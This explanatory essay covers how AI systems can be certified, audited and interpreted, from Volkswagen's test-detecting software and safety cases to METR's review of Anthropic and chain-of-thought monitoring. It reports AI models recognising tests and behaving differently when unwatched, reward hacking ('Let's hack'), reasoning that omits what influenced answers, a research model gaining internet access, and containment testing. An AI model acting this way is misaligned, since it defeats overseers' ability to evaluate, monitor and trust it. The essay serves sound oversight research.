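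AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does. For medical devices that evolve after they go on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration has a "Predetermined Change Control Plan", according to Rost. Before the agency approves the device, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. This works best when the maker can foresee what will change, which is harder with a general-purpose AI model than with a program that reads X-rays.

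### Volkswagen: a test the software could recognise

In a September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained how Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed their emissions tests. The cars' software detected the standard laboratory test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

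Researchers at West Virginia University discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted more pollution on the road than in the laboratory test by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A regulator could not have discovered this by repeating the laboratory test. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted cheating on the test only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

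The opacity again came from concealment, but this time the company had also built it into the product. Rost lists this as the adversarial form of opacity, which disclosure supposedly can't cure. But disclosing Volkswagen's code could have exposed the concealment, because engineers had written the rule that made the cars behave differently under test, and a careful reader could have found it. When an AI model behaves differently under test, nobody wrote a rule for that behavior, so the developer has none to disclose.

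The road test is easier to copy, because a developer can examine samples of a model's real work, where the model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. This is a good way to measure common faults but a poor way to find out whether a model would do something catastrophic, since certification is meant to establish that beforehand.

### Safety cases

A certifier that can't measure a risk can ask the maker for a safety case, which is an argument that the risk is low. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it were able to, that it is trustworthy enough not to try even if it could get past the controls, or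 that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. A reviewer can find flaws in any of these arguments without being able to interpret the network.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it also said it now requires a review before its staff can use a research model and again before the model is released. That autumn, it had paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access.

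A safety case can too easily persuade people who already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the hazard. It failed largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying must be safe. A safety case therefore needs a reader willing to reject it, preferably from outside the company.

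METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic, whose risk reports resemble safety cases. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and judged that the report presented the evidence clearly for the most part. In May, METR was more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR could identify these ordinary faults of reasoning without special insight into how the model works.

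### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could show

METR's next assignment, for which it took no payment, went further. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

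Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said an overall figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

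Readers can't check the judgement behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so that confidential information wouldn't help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. In its letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

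The access was still worth having, because it showed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a limit that the public report said had not been reached. That report, published in August, had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR calculated from the company's own figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

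The main obstacle for the public is secrecy, which Anthropic could end. But publishing everything would not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could check whether METR's interpretation was reasonable without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. Even then, the two evaluators would be vouching only for an estimate of how fast a company is moving. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so its assessment does not certify that any of them is safe.

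### Auditors by the end of the year

Other companies will soon have outside auditors too. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord a self-regulatory framework centred on internal controls and independent audits.

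The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. No date is set for finishing an audit. The order is odd, because the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they would presumably check. An accountant, by contrast, compares a company's books with accounting rules that already exist and that the company didn't write.

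Firms that sell audits have complained that the accord leaves their trade unregulated. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both writers would gain from rules that favour established firms, but they describe a familiar problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States set up a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI accord is voluntary, and for now the company and its auditor will largely decide between them what an audit under it means.

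### Complete records that nobody can read

An auditor with full access to a system's records can still be unable to interpret them. Inca officials kept records on khipus, bundles of knotted cords. Hundreds survive, and scholars can read the numbers on many, but the people who knew what the numbers referred to are long dead. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) describes a similar risk in AI systems, where the records survive but the practice of reading them disappears.

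Suppose the plumber's bank replaces its single model with several AI agents. One collects documents, another scores applicants, and a third applies the bank's lending policy. An employee approves the result. Two years after the bank turned the plumber down, an ombudsman opens the logs. Tallam distinguishes three kinds of problem the ombudsman might face.

- **Missing evidence.** The log shows that the agents used a bank statement, but nobody saved it. The ombudsman knows what to look for and can ask the plumber for a copy.
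- **Ambiguous evidence.** An agent retrieved her tax return, but the log doesn't show whether it affected the score. He can hear arguments from both sides.
- **Structurally unreadable evidence.** The agents were handling hundreds of applications at once, under rules that changed during the week, and the logs don't show which actions belonged to which application or whose authority they were under. The engineers who could have sorted it out have left. He has every event and no case to judge.

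Tallam thinks the unreadable kind calls for more than lower confidence in the result. If a system can't preserve a readable account of an important action, it should block the action, narrow the agents' permissions or send the matter to a person. To prevent the problem, developers would attach a receipt to each important decision. It would record who made the request, on what authority, which evidence the agents used, which they were not allowed to see, which software version ran and what the outcome was. Developers would write the receipt for outsiders, such as a court.

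Tallam gives no example of this happening in an AI system, nor any measure of how often it might. The idea is plausible because banks already have a version of the problem with their old software. Like Scott's maps, a receipt will leave out whatever its designers didn't think to record.

### When the auditor is also an AI

People can't review everything that AI agents do, so developers have other AI models review it. An AI auditor can read every entry in a log when a human team could read only a sample, and it can try thousands of attacks overnight. OpenAI says that its strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs. METR also used AI when it assessed Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens for using its models, and that METR used most of the tokens for data analysis. So Anthropic's own models probably helped to analyse the evidence about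 the company.

Using one AI model to audit another may work well, but somebody then has to vouch for the auditor. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed an agent's actions and flagged whether the agent was pursuing a second task besides its assigned one. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. If weaker reviewers do worse, as seems likely, the most capable model is the hardest to audit, because no stronger model is available to review it.

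People can test an auditor by planting faults for it to find. By the earlier arithmetic, the auditor must catch all of about 3,000 planted faults to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. The result would cover only the kinds of fault people thought to plant.

Using several auditors helps less than it seems to, because they may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each wrong one time in a million. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong in any given hour is about one in a hundred million. If the errors tend to coincide, it could be as high as about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written separately from the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would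 have. AI models from different companies learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be more independent than those programs' errors were, and the errors of two copies of the same model would be even less independent.

How much people have to trust an AI auditor also depends on what it reports. If it finds a fault, it can supply an input that makes the system fail, and anyone can run that input to check. When it reports no faults, people have to rely on its track record unless a formal proof backs the result, which is possible only for properties that developers can state exactly. OpenAI's containment tests have the same weakness, since a break-out would be obvious, but a week without one shows only that the models doing the testing didn't get out.

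## Is there a limit to what people can come to understand?

People who fail to understand a machine's result may have reached one of three limits. The result may depend on an idea that no human mind could grasp. Its explanation may use only ideas people can grasp but take more than a lifetime to work through. Or people could learn any one result within weeks, but new results arrive faster than they can learn them. Training more people would help mainly with the third limit, so it matters which one they have reached.

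### Ideas that no human could grasp

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI may produce theories that fit every experiment but stay "fundamentally outside the reach of human scientific culture". In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that theory. Armadillos are closed to arithmetic, and monkeys are presumably closed to the concept of an electron. McGinn sees no reason to expect that humans can understand everything.

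McGinn's own candidate for something people can't understand is how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people have only two sources for the concepts needed to understand this. Through introspection, they know their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Observing the brain gives them concepts of things in space, such as cells and currents, which don't seem to explain why experience exists at all. McGinn concludes that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, and that people can't form a concept of it. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because descendants with larger frontal lobes would still draw on the same two sources.

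Arias Domínguez (2019) objects in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that this is an intuition, not an argument, and that it fits poorly with intellectual history. McGinn himself gives the example of John Locke, who thought the true science of matter would always be beyond people. Physics seems to have proved Locke wrong. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his reasoning doesn't extend to mathematics, because he accepts that people seem to form mathematical concepts without relying on perception or introspection. His reasoning therefore gives no reason to think that any theorem AI has proved is beyond human understanding.

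The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view, that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being could. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can run any program, given enough time and memory. Minds with more speed and memory would differ from ours only in degree, he says, and people can add to both with technology. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that human brains aren't built for. Deutsch replies that any specialised part of a brain must be some kind of computer, so an artificial device could do its job for someone who lacked it.

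Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Critics in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* add that a finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. A person can also run a program without understanding it. A clerk with enough paper and several lifetimes could carry out every step of Lean's check by hand and learn that the Riemann hypothesis is true without learning why it is true.

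McGinn and Deutsch disagree less about what people can understand now than about what they could understand in principle. McGinn assumes that notes, instruments and extra time make no difference to a closed problem, because they only supply more material for the same kinds of concept. Deutsch assumes that people have all the notes, instruments and time they need, along with brain implants that nobody has built. He also assumes that the learner wants to learn. He mentions a friend who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of it, but will never want it enough to go through the process of learning. So Deutsch could be right about what people can understand in principle even if nobody ever understands a particular theory.

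No result from AI so far looks closed in McGinn's sense. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of theorems from Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each one cited. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human ones. But the theorems are elementary geometry, so an unfamiliar style doesn't put a proof beyond human reach. In May 2026 mathematicians could read and judge an AI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One of them writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, it would have deserved acceptance "without any hesitation".

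An idea that people could never understand would be hard to recognise, since it would look like one that nobody has understood yet. McGinn concedes that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

### Explanations that are too long

A mathematician who reads ten pages every working day for forty years will read about 100,000 pages. The 60,000-page prose version of Alpöge's Riemann proof would take more than half of that career to read, although the rewrite of the Lean code suggests that most of that length was avoidable. Judging whether an explanation must be long requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on how it was first written.

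The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of ones and zeros, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. A one-line program can print "01" half a million times, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, Chaitin writes that "comprehension is compression". He treats a scientific theory as a program that computes the data, and says it explains nothing unless it is shorter than the data.

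Most strings can't be compressed by much, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that produces one of them and is at least ten bits shorter has at most n − 10 bits, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−10) = 2^(n−9) − 1 programs of that length or less. Each program produces at most one string, so less than 2^(n−9)/2^n = 1/512 of the strings can be shortened by ten bits or more.

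The counting argument applies to strings picked at random. AI models don't pick proofs or designs at random, so the argument doesn't show that most of what they find has no short explanation. A better argument is that automatic searches usually return tangled designs, but a search may have missed a simpler one.

Nobody can tell by inspection whether a neural network's numbers have a short description. The digits of π look random, yet a short program prints them. Mathematicians have also proved that any consistent set of axioms has a cut-off length, and that nobody can use those axioms to prove that any particular string needs a program longer than the cut-off. For the usual axioms, the cut-off is probably no more than a few pages of code. So even if researchers search for decades without finding a short description of a network, they will never be able to prove that its shortest description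 runs to hundreds of pages.

A short program may also explain nothing. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, so the rules of the game and a modest amount of training code are enough to generate its millions of adjustable numbers. But that code doesn't explain why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces a result, not how long the program takes to run, and a person who wants an explanation can't replay millions of games in her head.

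### Proofs that a new assumption can shorten

Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem concerns the length of proofs. An example involves the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10^100 symbols". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the sentence had such a proof, the axioms would also imply that the proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. It can be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking every text with fewer than 10^100 symbols and finding that none is a proof of it, but that proof itself has at least 10^100 symbols. The argument above is much shorter because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which can't be proved in Peano arithmetic.

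Gödel showed that, for any computable formula chosen in advance, stronger axioms shorten some proofs by more than the formula specifies. Some theorems therefore have only hopelessly long proofs from a given set of axioms. Nobody has shown that the theorems AI has proved are among them. The result also gives some reason for hope, because a theorem with only hopelessly long proofs from one set of axioms may have a short proof from another.

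New ideas can also shorten a proof without new axioms. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824, though he kept the proof terse because he was paying for the printing.

Current AI proofs seem to be much longer than they need to be. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs with versions that use no lemmas. A writer can prove a lemma once and then cite it, but without lemmas has to repeat the argument in full wherever it is needed. AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the logical compression available to them, compared with 73 per cent for the mostly human-written proofs in Mathlib. In proofs that used no automated tactics, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. The length of an AI-written proof is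 therefore a poor guide to how long the argument needs to be.

### Systems with no shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes a limit on prediction that he calls computational irreducibility. Some systems follow simple rules, yet the only way to find out what they will do is to run every step. Rule 30, for example, repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, but much of the resulting pattern looks random. Wolfram argues that no mind or machine can generally predict such a system's behaviour without running every step, because the system's computation is as sophisticated as theirs, a principle he defends but has not proved.

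If the principle holds, it limits AI as well. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of how one such row of cells develops. The network predicted the simple stretches correctly but usually got the details of the complicated ones wrong.

So when AI gets a prediction right by a shortcut, irreducibility can't be why people fail to understand it. GraphCast forecasts the weather with far less computation than it takes to solve the physical equations, so it must be using what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility, an aspect of the system that can be worked out with limited effort. But GraphCast's shortcut is encoded in millions of numbers, and we can't tell from Wolfram's argument whether a person could state it in a page.

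*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) comes closer to a proof about AI itself. It shows that if an AI system performs well in a complex enough environment, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful to its behaviour. This is roughly because a completely faithful explanation would let a reader work out everything the system does, so it can't leave out the complexity that makes the system perform well. This rules out a short, exact account of the bank's whole credit model. But the plumber only wants to know about one refusal, and the paper recommends explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

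### How much a person can consider at once

Even a fairly short explanation can fail if the reader has to keep too many things in mind at once. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) with 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading statistical graphs. For each problem, participants saw a bar chart of invented data with an incomplete description, and chose the wording that made the description match the chart. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. A third variable could change how much the type of cake matters, and so on.

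The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) compared one three-way interaction with two two-way interactions that had the same number of bars and about as many words, to measure the effect of complexity rather than quantity. It made the same kind of comparison between one four-way interaction and two three-way interactions. Participants became significantly slower and less accurate between three-way and four-way interactions. One said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance.

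Halford concluded that four variables are about the limit, and added that people couldn't understand a five-dimensional world. The second claim goes too far, because mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with hundreds of dimensions by using algebra rather than picturing them. The experiment deliberately used problems that are hard to break into smaller ones, but it still suggests that a model can become too complex for people to follow with only a few interacting variables. The plumber was refused because of an interaction among three variables, and the bank's model has enough variables to use much larger interactions.

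People get around the limits of working memory by chunking, which means treating several things as one. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of young adults' working memory at three to five meaningful items, and a meaningful item can contain a great deal. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) describes how people can remember longer strings of ones and zeros by recoding them. If they take the digits in threes and give each of the eight possible triples a name from 0 to 7, eighteen digits become six. Good notation does the same kind of chunking on paper. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of electromagnetism had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside later condensed into four by writing them with vectors.

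However, chunking requires a learner to memorise the code first, and recoding ones and zeros ten at a time would take 1,024 names. Larger chunks are practical only if a few patterns keep recurring. Chess masters can recall a position from a real game after a brief look, but they lose most of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are arranged at random.

A chunk also hides the relations inside it. Speed combines distance and time into one quantity, but a person has to separate them again to work out how far a car will go in twice the time. Chunking therefore works badly when everything affects everything else. Nobody could explain Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, by treating its cells as separate switches.

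### Results that arrive too fast

People read ordinary prose at about 250 words a minute, and mathematics far more slowly. One copy of a large language model can write more than 2,000 words a minute, and AI companies run many thousands of copies at once. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) predicts that networks of formal proofs that agents maintain will grow faster than anyone can read them. It proposes that a research group's software help the group decide which results deserve attention.

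Expert hours are a better measure than reading speed, because reading a proof once is rarely enough to understand it. Number theorists worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within 13 days. If one specialist spent two weeks on each of the 377 results OpenAI announced along with it, the work would take about 15 years. The profession has tens of thousands of members and already publishes more than 100,000 papers and books a year, so it could probably handle that total. But only a handful of specialists can follow some of the results, and more keep arriving. Each human-written paper also comes with at least one person who already understands it.

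The pace had picked up before October. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists disproofs of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture on 23 July 2026 and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture a week later, then ten further advances from OpenAI on 1 August. Some results are easier to absorb than others, since a counterexample may be quick to check even if it was hard to find. For longer arguments, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of using AI in a branch of analysis, reports that plausible proofs became much easier to produce than to check. Tao worries about a growing backlog because of this imbalance.

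In mathematics, the gap in understanding so far comes mostly from AI producing proofs faster than people read them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses a 166-page AI proof that, as far as its writer knew in September, nobody had read in full. At ten pages a day, reading it would take less than a month. The essay raises the fear that later proofs will be too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime, but it treats this one as probably readable. Much AI-written software also goes unread even though people could read it.

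Some proofs and explanations may be too long for a person to follow. Mathematicians have cut the number of arrangements in the four-colour proof to 633, but after fifty years they still have no proof that a person could check without a computer. There may be no accurate summary of a network like GraphCast that a meteorologist could learn, though researchers have only recently begun to look for one. Evidence of this kind of limit would have to come from results that capable people have tried hard for years to simplify without success, not from proofs that nobody has read.

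That evidence is also harder to collect when results arrive quickly. Abel's short proof came 25 years after Ruffini's long one, at a time when mathematicians had few comparable results to study. In a field that receives hundreds of new results a day, most may stay in the form the machine first produced, and nobody will find out how short their explanations could have been.

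## Can interpretability research keep AI-run systems readable?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does, ideally from its internal workings. Researchers keep looking for a short explanation of a neural network because nobody can prove that none exists. Some score the inputs to a finished model by their effect on its output, while others build models simple enough to read. Others break a network's internal activity into parts, or read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

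### Scoring the inputs

In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which explains one decision at a time without looking inside the model. To explain the plumber's refused loan, LIME would create thousands of slightly altered copies of her application and run them through the bank's model. It would then fit a simple formula to the model's decisions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. LIME's explanation is the list of inputs with the largest weights in that formula.

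Ribeiro's team tested LIME, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a classifier's prediction, on a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing ten of its predictions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

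SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, takes the difference between the model's average output and its output for one applicant, and divides it among the inputs. In principle, it adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output.

Suppose the bank's model gives nearly everyone a 5 per cent risk of default, but gives 14 per cent to people who combine irregular income, a recent move and a certain pattern of card use. Whatever order the three factors are added in, the risk rises only with the last one, so SHAP gives each of them 3 points. The plumber might conclude that a steady income would reduce her risk to 11 per cent, when it would reduce it to 5. Separate scores can't show that the risk depends on the combination. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues also found in 2022 that explanation methods often disagree about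 which inputs mattered most, so a bank could pick the explanation it liked best.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would itself be a readable model and could replace the black box. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives it can't tell where.

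Her group's program CORELS searches data for the best short list of rules. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, it found a list that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as the sentencing program COMPAS. A defendant can read the list and object to it, for example because it treats young men and young women differently.

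Rudin expects this to work often because, when data are noisy, many models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her claim, like a similar one by Cofone and Strandburg, is most convincing for systems that score people. For work such as writing software or proving theorems, researchers have to study the networks themselves.

### Features and circuits

A single neuron in a network often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, which is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes the neurons' activity at one point in the model, a list of numbers x, and turns it into a much longer list f, whose entries researchers call features.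 It then uses f to rebuild an approximation of the original list, x̂. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the rebuilt list loses information, so it penalises setting every feature to zero. The second term adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Without it, the autoencoder could pass the information along in a form as tangled as the original. The number λ sets the weight of this second term. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which is how MacMillan and Ouellette recognised sea ice in GraphCast.

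Neither term measures whether a feature means anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A good score on the first term is therefore weak evidence that the features are real.

To find out how features work together, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates parts of the model. They could then trace which features activate which others on a given prompt, a pattern they call a circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for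 Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the intermediate step of identifying the state. It also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well their transcoder reproduced the behaviour of a small 18-layer model. On words that the model predicted correctly but without great confidence, the transcoder picked the same word half the time. When they study a single prompt, they fill the gap with error terms that nobody can interpret. They then remove about 90 per cent of the circuit's parts to make it readable, which reduces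 the behaviour it explains by about a fifth.

A circuit can also match a model's answers but misdescribe how the model reached them. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that the sparsity term can favour replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, because the single steps need fewer active features. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

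### Why leading groups gave up on a complete account

Some interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, did better and took little compute, so the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise matched the autoencoders' results with simpler methods on several practical tasks.

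Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thought by September 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. That December, the team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer models. It would instead pick safety-relevant tasks with measurable results and use whatever method worked.

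The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Volkswagen's cars had cheated laboratory tests by detecting them, using a rule in their code. The researchers partly solved the same problem in a model with no such rule to find, without needing a complete account of the model.

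One critic commented on the post that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time. However, Lindsey and colleagues, who have taken circuit analysis furthest, report that faithfully describing even simple behaviour seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If so, a complete account would be too long for anyone to use.

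### Reading what the model writes down

Language models also write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which people can read without special tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called this a unique but fragile opportunity for safety. They gave two reasons why monitoring it can work. First, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word, so a long enough calculation has to go through the written text, which the model uses as working memory. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

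The second reason is weaker, because a habit can change. Korbak and colleagues warned that further training could make the text drift from ordinary English, that rewarding reasoning for looking good could make it less truthful, and that new kinds of network might reason without words. They asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

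Readable reasoning can still leave out what influenced a model's answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning omitted it 75 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's omitted it 61 per cent of the time. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used different hints, and R1's reasoning omitted them only 41 per cent of the time. A related model that DeepSeek had not trained to reason left them out 93 per cent of the time.

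*Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up on models that anyone can download, found that they did not mention about 10 to 60 per cent of the hints, depending on the model. It also cites a test on logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Because the results vary so much, an overseer can learn little from an average about whether a model will mention the next thing that influences it.

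Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how much a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Other AI models then predicted the original model's answer in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes, so an improvement from 80 to 85 per cent accuracy scores 25 per cent. The models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

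But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions that models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that an explanation was false. This also applies to the hint experiments.

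### What has happened since 2025

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter, less informative reasoning, including more chains of thought that are empty or nearly empty. When Astra writes at length, a monitor can usually follow its reasoning about as well as that of earlier models. One exception was a set of health questions on which a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what appeared to be independent grounds for them, much as in the hint experiments.

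Astra can also do far more without writing anything down, which weakens the first of the joint paper's two reasons for optimism. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

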